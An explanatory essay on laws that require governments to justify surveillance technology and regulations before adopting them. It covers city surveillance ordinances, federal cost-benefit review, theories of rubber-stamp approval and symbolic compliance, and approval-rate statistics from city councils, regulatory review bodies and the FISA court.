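# Pre-deployment harm-benefit justification requirements and how agencies satisfy them

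## What a justification requirement asks for

A justification requirement is a legal duty to show, before acting, that an action's benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States, such duties fall mostly on public bodies. In some cities, the police may not install license plate readers until the city council has received a written report on the system's likely effects on civil liberties and has voted that the system is worth having. A federal agency that wants to issue a costly regulation must first estimate the rule's costs and benefits and send the estimate to the White House for review. Governments have begun to ask for similar documents, called AI impact assessments, before an agency uses an AI system.

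Ordinarily a department with a budget can buy what it likes, and people who object have to find out about the purchase and then complain, sue or campaign. A justification requirement makes the department argue its case first. Sceptics doubt that reviewers ever refuse anything, that a small harm to each of a million people gets counted, and that a volunteer board has time to check what a police department has written. How justified these doubts are depends partly on how the law is worded.

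### Six choices in the drafting

A justification requirement must specify who makes the proposal, what document they must submit, what standard the proposal must meet, who decides, what happens if nobody decides, and what the penalty is for proceeding without approval. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, publishes a model bill on surveillance technology for cities to copy. The current version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), specifies all six.

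The duty applies to any "municipal entity", so it covers a parks department as well as the police. A department needs approval before it applies for a grant, borrows equipment, or uses an approved tool for a new purpose. Requiring approval this early matters because cities get some of the most sophisticated equipment from federal sources, and a council that first hears of a system after the grant has arrived can refuse it only by turning down the money.

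The department must submit two documents. A surveillance impact report describes how the technology works, its purpose, its cost, the factors that will determine where it is deployed, any adverse effects on civil rights and liberties, and the specific measures that will guard against them. A use policy sets binding rules on permitted and forbidden uses, who may see the data, how long the city may keep it, and who else may receive it. The council decides after a public hearing. It may approve the proposal only if it determines that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any group.

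If the council never votes on a new tool, the department cannot have it. For tools already in use when the law takes effect, the model bill gives departments 120 days to begin the approval process. If the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of the submission, the department must stop using it. This default is easy to overlook, but it determines who benefits from delay. A department that can't use a tool without approval has every reason to submit a good application early, whereas if tools were allowed by default, an overworked reviewer could in effect approve one by never getting to it.

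Any person may sue over a breach and recover legal fees. A knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,500, and each use counts as a separate violation. The city must delete data it gathered unlawfully and may not use it as evidence against anyone.

Cities rarely adopt the whole package. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that almost all of these laws require approval by an elected body and most require an impact report and use policy, but only "many" require annual reports and "several" have any enforcement mechanism. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, an April 2021 comparison of sixteen local laws, found that ten let residents sue. Seattle limits them to court orders, Berkeley caps damages at $15,000, and Oakland allows actual damages and legal fees. Only two of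 the sixteen laws keep unlawfully gathered evidence out of court. Rebecca Williams, who made the comparison, found no ready evidence of how often, if ever, cities had used these powers.

### Where surveillance ordinances came from

The first of these laws followed two discoveries in Seattle. The city's police had bought small drones with a federal homeland security grant, and the council learned of them only in 2012, when records of federal drone permits became public. Early in 2013, residents noticed cameras going up along the waterfront as part of a wireless network funded by another federal grant. The mayor grounded the drones, and in March 2013 the council passed an ordinance requiring departments to get its approval to acquire surveillance equipment and to write rules for operating it. The ordinance defined equipment narrowly and had little enforcement. In 2017 the council replaced it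 with a broader law that also covers software and requires an impact report for each technology.

The idea became a template in the years between the two Seattle laws. In 2014 the ACLU of Northern California's *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* had the main parts: council approval before acquisition, an impact report, a use policy, yearly review and a finding that benefits outweigh costs. Santa Clara County in California passed a law of this kind in 2016. That September the national ACLU and its partners launched the Community Control Over Police Surveillance campaign with a sample bill. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, treat that bill as the model for the local laws that followed.

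Jurisdictions passed 21 of these laws in the campaign's first five years and about five more in the next nearly five. When Dayton and Detroit passed the 20th and 21st, the ACLU's Chad Marlow put the pace at one new law every 2.67 months, which, counting from the launch, places the 21st in about mid-2021. The campaign's own page, the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*, later listed 25 jurisdictions with 17.7 million residents. The ACLU of Wisconsin's page of the same name, last updated in March 2026, lists 26.

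Licence plate readers, camera systems that record passing number plates with the time and place and store them for search, have since revived interest in such requirements. One company, Flock Safety of Atlanta, runs more than 120,000 of these cameras. In August 2026, Urbana, Illinois, adopted an ordinance that requires council approval of new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026) reports that on 9 November the council in Quincy, Massachusetts, voted for a public hearing before the city signs a contract with a new surveillance company, after residents rallied outside against plate readers. It also reports the police chief's statement that the existing Flock cameras were still up but switched off. *Anchorage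 Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026) describes the reporting and oversight duties that Anchorage's assembly approved at about the same time for police drones, AI programs and other tools.

Atlanta's council followed in December with a unanimous vote. *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation* (Abusaid, 2026) describes a system that sorts all city-owned surveillance technology into three tiers, with extra oversight for the most sensitive tier and for any purchase above $100,000. A seven-member panel meets monthly to examine the classifications and recommend policy changes. Jason Dozier, who sponsored the legislation, told colleagues that the city did not even have a list of the tools its police were using. A law can be worth passing for that list alone, but a duty to list and classify tools requires much less than a duty to justify them. Counting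 Atlanta or Quincy among cities with "surveillance ordinances" hides that difference.

### A licence plate reader in San Diego

San Diego has one of the fuller procedures. *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), written by the reviewers on the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, explains the city's surveillance ordinance to departments step by step. The police department would follow these steps if, for example, it wanted to mount license plate readers on streetlights.

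Before submitting anything to the reviewers, the department holds a publicly announced community meeting in every council district where the cameras would stand. It then drafts the impact report and the use policy together. The guide recommends first collecting the facts about the technology, then listing the protections already in place, considering the effects on the community, and changing the protections to address any problems found. Each risk should have a control and a test of that control. For plate readers, a department worried that officers might search the database for private reasons could have the software require a valid incident number before each search, and an auditor could then try to search without one. To keep old scans from accumulating, the system could delete them after a set number of days, and the auditor could check for anything older.

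Under the ACLU bill, the use policy must explain why the retention period is no longer than absolutely necessary for the stated purpose. This requirement is demanding for license plate readers because nearly all the cars they record belong to people whom nobody suspects of anything, yet the database is more useful to detectives the longer it keeps the records.

The department sends both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board before it asks companies for bids. The board can recommend the purchase, recommend it with changes to the use policy, object, or make no recommendation. It has no veto. If it does nothing for 90 days, staff may go to the council without its advice.

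The ACLU bill forbids a hearing until both documents have been on the city's website for 21 days; the 2014 Californian model asked for 30 days and gave the council 45. At the hearing, San Diego's council applies the legal standard and may rewrite the use policy if the proposal falls short. If the police already run a plate reader network, they must stop using it unless the council approves it within four council meetings of first considering it. Delay at the council therefore hurts the department, whereas delay at the board helps it. San Diego, which had a backlog of existing tools to review, let departments keep using theirs under existing contracts until 9 September 2026.

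After approval, the department must report by 1 February each year on how it used the cameras, how much data they gathered, which outside bodies received any of it and on what legal ground, and which changes altered the system's capabilities, including unrequested vendor updates. The board then advises again, and the council decides whether use may continue. For a new technology, this annual report is the first document that can contain evidence of what the cameras did in San Diego. The impact report is written before the first scan, so it has to rely on forecasts, the vendor's material and the experience of other cities.

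Fourteen of the sixteen laws in the Belfer Center comparison also have exceptions for emergencies, technical patches or large events. Some critics expect little from such a procedure even without these exceptions. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland describes how campaigners who want to end police surveillance object that the law gives the police steps to complete and then a ready answer to complaints. Southerland shares their aim and accepts much of this objection, but still thinks the transparency is valuable enough to build on.

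### What the council has to find

City laws with similar procedures can differ greatly in what they require the council to conclude. The code of the City of Berkeley (2018) is among the strictest. The council may approve a technology only after determining that its benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil liberties "to the maximum extent possible while serving its intended purposes", and that no feasible alternative would be about as useful with less effect on civil rights or liberties.

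The clause on alternatives can rule out a system that would pass a cost-benefit test. For example, a council might be choosing between two plate reader systems, one that keeps every scan for a year and one that deletes a scan at once unless it matches a stolen car. If the council judged that either was better than nothing, it could approve the first under a cost-benefit test alone. In Berkeley it could not, if it thought the second would serve the city about as well. San Diego has a similar clause, but the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board summarises it as a search for an effective alternative with less financial cost *and* less impact on rights. Read literally, that would let the council disregard a less intrusive system because it costs more.

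San Francisco's Board of Supervisors says it will approve a policy only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy safeguards civil rights and liberties, and the use will not discriminate or affect any community disproportionately. This standard does not mention alternatives. Palo Alto requires much less. Before approving, its council "shall assess" whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and should consider finances, services, privacy and civil liberties. As written, this would let the council find that the costs are greater and still vote yes.

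Berkeley imposes a duty to meet a standard, while Palo Alto imposes a duty to write or consider something. Only a standard can make an approval unlawful because of what the assessment contains. A proposer satisfies a duty to assess by producing the document. That duty can still do some good, because people behave differently when they have to write down their reasons, and opponents get a document to quote.

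Privacy impact assessments are the clearest federal example. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete one before they develop or buy information technology that handles information about identifiable people, or begin a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more members of the public. The assessment covers what information the agency collects, why, how it will use the information, with whom it will share it, what chance people have to consent, and how the agency will secure it. A chief information officer or equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it where practicable. The section does not require the agency to show that the system's benefits outweigh its harm to privacy, so an agency can comply by candidly describing a very intrusive system.

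Even the stricter wording specifies only what council members must find, and leaves them to decide how to reach that finding. None of these city laws assigns a value to a scanned plate or gives a unit for weighing a solved burglary against a record of a driver's movements. Berkeley's alternatives clause expressly depends on "the City Council's judgment".

### Regulatory impact analysis

Federal rulemaking does supply a unit, the dollar. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 directed agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires that the benefits "justify" the costs, a softer verb that leaves room for effects nobody can price. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* summarises the order as telling agencies to regulate only where the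 law requires it or needs interpreting, or where there is a compelling public need, and to assess the alternatives first, "including the alternative of not regulating".

For rules with an expected effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more, the agency writes a full regulatory impact analysis. The manual for these is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The marked-up revision that OMB (2023) released for comment shows the sequence. An analyst first describes a baseline, meaning what would happen with no new rule. Against it the analyst sets several alternatives, such as a stricter and a looser limit on a pollutant. Each alternative has effects, and the analyst estimates them and where possible monetises them, that is, gives them a dollar value: so many asthma attacks avoided at so much each. Later effects count for less than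 earlier ones, through a discount rate. The result is a net benefit for each alternative:

NB = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, …, T

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. Suppose a strict rule costs $100 million at the outset and yields benefits worth $10 million a year for the next fifteen years, while a loose rule costs $40 million and yields $5 million a year. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are these:

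| Discount rate | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| 3% | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| 7% | −8.9 | 5.5 |

Agencies should choose the approach with the highest net benefit unless a statute requires otherwise. At a 2% discount rate that is the strict rule, at 3% it is the loose rule by a small margin, and at 7% the strict rule does more harm than good. The facts about the pollutant are the same in every row. Any effect the analyst cannot monetise is left out of the sum, which is the same as counting it as zero, and appears only in the accompanying text.

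The agency then sends the draft rule and its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews significant rules. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and may clear it, negotiate changes or return it. Review normally lasts up to 120 days, and the agency may not publish the rule during that time. This hold is the order's main means of enforcement, because the order gives outsiders no right to sue an agency for violating it.

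### What the White House changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has kept Executive Order 12866 in force but changed much around it, starting with the manual, Circular A-4. A November 2023 revision had set the default discount rate at 2% and recommended weighting effects by who bears them and taking a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The White House list of memoranda dates the revision's withdrawal, and the return of the 2003 version, to 12 February 2025. That September, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told users of its air pollution calculator to apply rates of 3% and 7% where the default had been 2%. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative spotted this change and described it in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The table above shows roughly how such a change can affect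 a rule whose benefits arrive slowly.

A second change, Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, added a budget requirement to the benefit-cost test. It requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to more than offset the new rule's costs with savings from the repeals. In the worked example, the strict rule would need over $100 million of savings from elsewhere, however large its benefits were. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. The old test still formally applies, but a rule can now pass it comfortably and fail because the agency lacks offsetting savings.

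Repealing rules became easier in 2025. Executive Order 14219, issued in February, directed agencies to find and withdraw rules they judge unlawful, and an OIRA memorandum that October encouraged them to support repeals with legal argument instead of impact analysis. The memorandum also cut the maximum review to 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). A justification requirement presumes that whoever proposes a change must show it is worth making. Under this approach, an agency could repeal a rule whose benefits had once justified its costs without estimating what the public would lose.

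The administration widened the system in one respect, by extending OIRA review to independent agencies through Executive Order 14215. Earlier presidents had left those agencies out. In May 2025 OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center is accordingly less critical than Fraas and his co-authors. It concludes that impact analysis has become secondary to legal analysis but that the core of the system survives.

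The hardest case for that milder view is a January 2026 EPA rule on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. The agency published dollar figures for industry's costs and savings but none for health, breaking with about 30 years of practice, because it said the health estimates were too uncertain. Fraas and colleagues reply that the EPA's own scientific advisers had supported its earlier ways of handling that uncertainty, though they concede that previous administrations also issued favoured rules without adequate analysis. Still, an agency that is uncertain about a number should give a range, because leaving the number out biases the total in a known direction.

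*Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July the administration published a plan for 702 deregulatory actions with projected cost savings of $1.5 trillion, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before. Whether the repeals would leave the country better off depends on both these savings and the benefits the old rules would have continued to produce.

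## Theory: when a reviewer approves without checking

A law can specify what a city council must find before it approves a surveillance tool, but it cannot make the members read the evidence carefully. A vote for licence plate readers is recorded the same way whether the member studied the impact report or never opened it. Several theories predict when reviewers will look closely at the evidence, and how departments behave if they expect reviewers not to.

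### The decision to check

The model in this part is an illustration with invented numbers. A police department proposes a tool that is harmful with probability q and sound with probability 1 − q. A sound tool brings the city a benefit B, and a harmful one does net harm H. The reviewer counts only a share w of that harm, perhaps because the people harmed never come to meetings. A proper check, which might mean questioning the vendor and calling other cities, takes the reviewer an amount c of time and effort and always reveals whether the tool is harmful.

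A reviewer who doesn't check has to go by the average. Refusal is worth zero and approval is worth (1 − q)B − qwH, so the reviewer approves when (1 − q)B exceeds qwH. A reviewer who checks approves only the sound tools and gets (1 − q)B, less the cost of checking. The value of a check is the difference between (1 − q)B and the better of the two unchecked choices:

(1 − q)B − max[0, (1 − q)B − qwH] = min[(1 − q)B, qwH]

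A check prevents harm from unsound tools if the reviewer would otherwise have approved them, and preserves the benefit of sound tools if the reviewer would otherwise have refused them.

Let q = 0.2, B = 100, H = 300 and c = 10. The expected benefit is 80 and the expected harm is 60. A reviewer who counts all the harm (w = 1) gains 60 from a check that costs 10, so they check every proposal and refuse one in five. For a reviewer who counts a tenth of the harm (w = 0.1), a check is worth only 6, which is less than it costs, so they approve every proposal without checking. Under-counting the harm therefore removes the reason to check as well as the reason to refuse. The city gains an average of 20 per proposal, when it would have gained 70 with checking.

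The same reviewer can keep approving without checking even when the average proposal harms the city. If q rises to 0.3, a check is worth 9 to this reviewer, which is still not enough to justify one, although each approval now leaves the city 20 worse off on average.

A rise in c has a similar effect, and it reaches conscientious reviewers too. This table keeps q at 0.2:

| Share of harm counted (w) | Value of a check | c = 10 | c = 40 | c = 70 |
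|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Checks | Checks | Approves unchecked |
| 0.5 | 30 | Checks | Approves unchecked | Approves unchecked |
| 0.1 | 6 | Approves unchecked | Approves unchecked | Approves unchecked |

A council could thus go from refusing a fifth of proposals to refusing none because its only analyst left. Reviewers without time to check rely on what they already believe about the proposer. Overwork leads to approval here only because the expected benefit of an unread proposal, 80, is greater than its expected harm, 60. For a reviewer who counts all the harm, the expected harm is greater once q passes 0.25. If q were 0.4, such a reviewer would refuse everything when unable to check, even though most proposals would still be sound.

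A law could forbid approval without a check. A reviewer who obeyed it could only check or refuse, so at q = 0.2 a check would be worth 80 no matter how little of the harm the reviewer counted. But outsiders cannot see whether the reviewer checked. They see a report, a hearing and a vote, and a reviewer can supply all three without looking closely at anything.

The model also assumes that a check reveals the truth, although the department proposing the tool wrote the main document and chose what to put in it. If the department's omissions hide half of the harmful tools from a reviewer who checks, a check is worth 30 instead of 60 to the reviewer who counts all the harm. A sceptical reviewer could treat a gap in the document as a sign of harm, which would give departments a reason to fill it, but only if the reviewer knows enough to notice the gap.

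The model also does not explain where w comes from. Some reviewers share the proposer's aims. A council member elected on a promise to cut car theft may see less net harm in plate readers than a civil liberties lawyer does. Shared aims can also help the review, since a department may be franker with a reviewer it trusts. Whether such a reviewer is a flaw in the system depends on what the politicians who created it wanted from it.

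### Procedure as political control

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians write administrative procedures largely to keep agencies doing what the politicians want. Their *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) developed the argument and applied it to air pollution law. Instead of spending time watching an agency closely, politicians can make it easy for the groups they care about to notice a bad decision and complain, and then respond only to the complaints. Political scientists call such complaints "fire alarms".

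Alarms work best before the agency acts. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a law, and the agency then carries it out in a way the president likes better than the original deal. Correcting the agency takes a new law, which the president can veto, so even perfect monitoring would not restore the deal. A duty to announce plans, take comments and give reasons slows the agency down while its opponents can still stop it. In 2012, by contrast, Seattle's council learned of police drones only after the city owned them.

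Procedures also determine whose information matters. McCubbins and colleagues compare the rules for drugs and chemicals. A company must prove that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas a regulator had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before keeping it off the market. Where the science is uncertain, the side without the burden of proof tends to win. Legislators can "stack the deck" in this way for the groups they favour, and policy then follows those groups' wishes without further legislation.

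On this theory, a council that reads few reports may be doing so deliberately, relying on objectors to find the bad proposals. In the model, an objection that raised the chance of harm to 0.4 would make a check worth 12 even to the reviewer who counts a tenth of the harm, enough to justify making it. But this works only if somebody finds it worthwhile to object. A firm facing a $50 million compliance bill will hire a lawyer, while a driver whose number plate enters a database probably won't. McCubbins and colleagues note that an agency depends less on well-organised interests if it has the money to gather its own information and to help poorly organised groups take part. Without funding for that help, few people will object to a diffuse harm.

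The evidence for political control is mixed. Radaelli and De Francesco's (2010) survey of the research, *Regulatory impact assessment*, describes a study by Farrow of how White House review treated rules with a high cost per life saved. The type of rule and the budgets of the trade groups opposing it predicted rejection better than the cost per life saved, as we would expect if organised objectors drive the review. But Woods analysed a survey of US state administrators and found that where regulatory analysis was required, they tended to perceive elected officials as having less influence over the content of rules, especially where a rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. Perceptions are an imperfect measure of influence, but this result is the opposite of what the theory predicts. One possible reason is that politicians find it hard to answer an agency's argument when it is backed by technical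 analysis.

The theory is also incomplete because it focuses on what politicians want from a procedure. Radaelli and De Francesco point out that the standard version does not explain how the agency responds.

### Documents in place of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed such an account from employment law. American civil rights law forbids discrimination but does not clearly define it. Employers therefore had to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance (*Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations). In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) describes how personnel professionals and lawyers then presented the law to employers as a risk to manage. Employers responded with visible structures, such as diversity offices and training, and copied them from one another. Managers recast the law's aims in business terms. When employees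 complained or sued, employers pointed to the structures, and judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance, even in workplaces that remained unequal.

A justification requirement leaves similar room for interpretation, because "outweigh" is at least as vague as "discrimination". A police department could appoint a privacy officer, adopt a template and file a complete report on every tool, yet still buy what it would have bought anyway. If the council treats a complete file as proof that the department weighed the harms, the requirement can fail without anyone lying. Edelman did not think this outcome inevitable, because compliance staff who believe in the law's purpose can use the same structures to change what the organisation does.

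Politicians can have their own reasons to prefer a symbolic requirement. Radaelli and De Francesco observe that announcing a duty to assess costs little and pleases business and international organisations at once. Writing guidelines, staffing an oversight office and making departments comply are expensive, and the benefits may arrive only after the next election.

Radaelli (2010), in *Rationality, Power, Management and Symbols*, turned these rival explanations into four "images" of regulatory impact assessment and tested them on six countries and the European Union. In the rational image, governments use assessment to choose better policies. In the political image, they use it to control the bureaucracy. In the third, assessment is part of public management reform, and in the fourth it is symbolic action. The results fitted the management image best overall. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands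 ranked high on symbolic action, while the United States, and to a lesser extent Canada and Britain, used assessment for several purposes at once. The European Union used assessment more than Radaelli had expected. Governments therefore use similar documents for different purposes, so a finding that assessment is mostly symbolic in Sweden is weak evidence about the United States.

### What survives partial compliance

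Selbst, a law professor, applied Edelman's work to AI. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) is about laws that would require a company to assess an algorithm's possible harms before using it. Such laws are meant to make developers consider harms while a design is still easy to change. They are also meant to leave a record of what developers decided and tested, so that governments can learn to write better rules.

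The companies have the expertise and the information, so any such law leaves them discretion, and Selbst expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to shape how they use it. The first goal will therefore succeed only in organisations that are, in Selbst's words, "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second can succeed anyway, because even if forty companies file self-serving accounts of how they tested hiring software, a regulator can still learn which tests exist and which ones nobody runs. This is persuasive as long as the accounts are specific, since a regulator would learn very little from forty copies of the same template.

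Selbst writes mainly about private firms but notes that public agencies also reinterpret outside demands in terms of their main mission. A police department may come to treat a civil liberties report as a step in buying equipment. Selbst proposes that the law set minimum substantive standards, concrete enough to check easily, and name the kinds of harm an assessment must cover. In the model, the first measure lowers c and the second keeps w from falling to zero. A rule that plate readers delete unmatched scans within a day would do both, since an auditor could test it in an afternoon. Selbst concedes that firms facing concrete rules may aim only to meet them and treat the regulator as an adversary.

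### Improvement in expectation of review

These arguments suggest that a reviewer who refuses nothing is doing a poor job. The opposing prediction is that proposers drop or repair weak proposals because they expect someone to check them, so a good reviewer may also refuse almost nothing.

One addition to the model shows this. One idea in five still starts out harmful, but the department can now repair it, at a quarter of what approval is worth to the department. It will do so if it expects the reviewer to check more than a quarter of proposals. A reviewer who counts all the harm will check only if more than one proposal in thirty is harmful, because at that rate the expected harm from an unchecked proposal is 300 divided by 30, or 10, which equals the cost of a check. If departments repaired everything, checking would stop being worthwhile, and then the repairs would stop too. The two sides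 settle where one proposal in thirty is harmful and the reviewer checks a quarter of all proposals.

This reviewer refuses one proposal in 120, an approval rate of just over 99%. The reviewer who counts a tenth of the harm never checks, gives departments no reason to fix anything, and approves 100%. The approval rates are nearly the same, but about one in forty of the tools the first reviewer approves is harmful, compared with one in five for the second.

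Departments may improve their proposals even when they don't fear refusal. Selbst cites Karkkainen's work on the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law from which most impact assessments descend. Under that law, a full environmental impact statement is expensive, but a proposer who follows practices that agencies have already accepted can file a much shorter document. Avoiding the full statement's expense gives proposers a reason to design less damaging projects from the start.

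Such deterrence is hard to show because there is no record of the bad rules that agencies never wrote. Radaelli and De Francesco report that Hahn and Tetlock, reviewing US studies in 2008, found that agencies' economic analysis consistently fell below the official guidelines and saw little sign that economics had changed many decisions. Hahn and Tetlock still thought that analysis had made some difference at the margin, where small changes to a major rule can be worth large sums. They also thought it had deterred some bad rules, though they found this harder to prove.

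This explanation warrants caution for two reasons. First, any reviewer with a perfect approval record can claim to have deterred bad proposals, so the claim needs support from drafts, withdrawals or changes in what departments submit. Second, changes made before review may not benefit the public. Radaelli and De Francesco mention a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency who compared formal rulemaking procedures to Kabuki theatre, because the agency had made its real deals with pressure groups beforehand. Departments that anticipate review will fix what they expect the reviewer to notice. If the reviewer cares about price and ignores drivers' privacy, the department will submit a cheaper system that keeps just as many scans.

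### What each theory predicts

All of these theories are compatible with high approval rates, so telling them apart requires evidence from the documents and the department's later conduct. Some of the predictions below do not appear in this form in the original works, but they follow from the arguments.

| Theory | Approval rates | Documents | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly checking and under-counted harm | Near 100% for proposers the reviewer trusts, and higher as workload grows | Errors and gaps go unchallenged | Harms that a check would have caught appear in use |
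| Political control | High, with refusals where organised groups object | Most detail on effects that favoured groups care about | Follows those groups' wishes as they change |
| Symbolic compliance | High whatever the document contains | Complete, alike and vague about harm | Much the same as before the law |
| Selbst's institutional view | High, unless the law sets concrete minimum standards | Self-serving but useful in bulk | Improves mainly in organisations that already care |
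| Improvement in expectation of review | High, with weak proposals withdrawn or amended early | Real changes between drafts | Better than before the law, and worse if review lapses |

The best test would be a change in the reviewer's circumstances, such as a city hiring a full-time analyst for its advisory board. If the board had approved proposals without checking because checking took too much work, refusals and amendments should rise within months. If departments also respond to the prospect of review, refusals should then fall as proposals improve. If compliance is symbolic, the reports should get longer but the police should still buy the same cameras.

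## Counts of approvals, changes and refusals

Every theory in the last section predicts high approval rates, and the counts match. By late 2021, Seattle's council had rejected none of the technologies it had reviewed. The city's ordinance requires the council to vote on each technology but, unlike the ACLU's model bill, sets no standard for the decision, so a member who wants to refuse has no legal test to cite. In October 2024 the council approved two more police systems, a network of street cameras and a real-time crime centre.

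### One rejection in California

*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet urging Portland, Oregon, to pass a surveillance ordinance, covers California's seven such ordinances from the first, in June 2016, to 6 January 2022. In that time, the governing bodies permanently rejected one proposal and sent several back for more analysis or a better policy. They never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already owned. The fact sheet does not count the bans on face recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, because no department had proposed using it.

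Figures in a footnote allow a rough estimate of the approval rate. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about ten policies each, for a total of about 190. With one rejection, the approval rate would be 99.5%. However, some of these policies may not have reached a vote, and Santa Clara County accounts for two-thirds of them.

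The fact sheet presents the small number of refusals as a selling point. It quotes the police chief of Davis, who had no real complaints about the process and said the council had "approved most of what we've asked for". The campaigners behind it wanted to reassure Portland's officials that the law would not be a burden, so they had little reason to emphasize conflict. But they also wrote that comments from the public and outside experts usually led to several amendments before a policy passed, and a count of final votes leaves these out.

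It also misses purchases that never reach a vote. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found active oversight in seven of the fourteen places and none in four: Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Palo Alto. Two other laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not establish what had happened in Nashville. The four inactive places tend to be small, and their police may have bought nothing. But months after Seattle's first law took effect in 2013, the police had not submitted a single technology, and in 2016 reporters revealed that they had secretly acquired software for monitoring social media without a council vote.

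San Francisco's count became harder to interpret after voters passed Proposition E in March 2024. The measure lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, so an approval may now come long after the technology is in use.

### Rules that change during review

Reviewers of regulations rarely refuse them either, but they keep better records of what happens before the final decision. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group critical of White House review, examined 6,194 OIRA reviews completed between October 2001 and June 2011. Agencies changed 64% of rules during review under President George W. Bush and 76% under President Obama. OIRA formally returned far fewer rules to agencies. The best-known return came in September 2011, when OIRA sent back the EPA's stricter ozone limit after Obama had asked the agency to withdraw it.

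Returns are rare partly because an agency that expects one can amend or withdraw the rule first. The share of changed rules is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because OIRA's records don't distinguish between a looser pollution limit that the office demanded and a paragraph that the agency corrected on its own initiative. A change can also make a rule worse. The Center complained that OIRA was weakening protections for health and the environment, so it read the 76% as evidence of too much interference.

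The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews a department's impact assessment before the commissioners consider the proposal, and gives a positive or negative opinion. The board's annual reports count first opinions separately from final ones. The first opinion was negative for 42% of assessments in 2016, 43% in 2017 and 28% in 2018. A department that gets a negative opinion normally rewrites the assessment and submits it again. Most then pass, so a count of final opinions alone would make the board look nearly as lenient as Seattle's council.

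A negative opinion is a judgement on the analysis, though, and a department can fix its analysis without changing the policy. The same is true in Britain, where the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel, rates whether an assessment is fit for purpose. In its early years the committee failed a substantial minority of first submissions. Ministers could still go ahead, because the committee rates the evidence for a policy, not whether the policy is a good idea. A city council that votes down a camera system takes a more drastic step than either body, so we should expect such votes to be less common.

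### How little an approval rate can prove

In the last section's illustration, departments that expected scrutiny repaired most of their bad proposals, and a careful reviewer refused only one proposal in 120. The chance that such a reviewer refuses nothing in n decisions is (119/120)ⁿ. That chance is 92% for ten decisions, the average in the six smaller Californian programmes, and still 20% for 190 decisions. An observer would have to see about 360 approvals in a row before the chance that a careful reviewer would produce them fell below 5%.

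The inputs are invented, but most cities do decide too few proposals for anyone to infer much from a perfect approval record about how carefully they review them. California's one rejection in about 190 is close to what the careful reviewer would produce, but a council that read nothing and gave way once to a crowded hearing would have the same record. It is unlikely, though, that a fifth of proposals reached the councils in a harmful state and that the councils checked them all properly. They would then have refused dozens, so either departments were submitting better proposals than that or the councils were missing bad ones.

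The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and decides whether the US may monitor people whom the government suspects of acting for foreign powers. The court's approval rate is close to 100%, but the approvals include applications that it modified. For 2012, the Justice Department reported 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance. The government withdrew one, and the court denied none and modified 40, or about 2%.

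Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 drew attention to such figures, and critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to senators that the yearly statistics covered only final applications. The government normally sends a draft about a week earlier. The court's lawyers question officials about it and tell them of any doubts the judge has. The government may then add information, accept tighter limits or drop the request. The court kept its own tally from July to September 2013 and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

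The public figures later moved in the same direction. For 2017, the administrative office of the federal courts reported on 1,614 applications, which covered more kinds of order than the 2012 figure. The court granted 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 outright, so it changed or refused 29%. Much of this more than tenfold increase since 2012 probably comes from counting what happened to the drafts as well as the final versions, since the judges are unlikely to have become that much stricter in five years.

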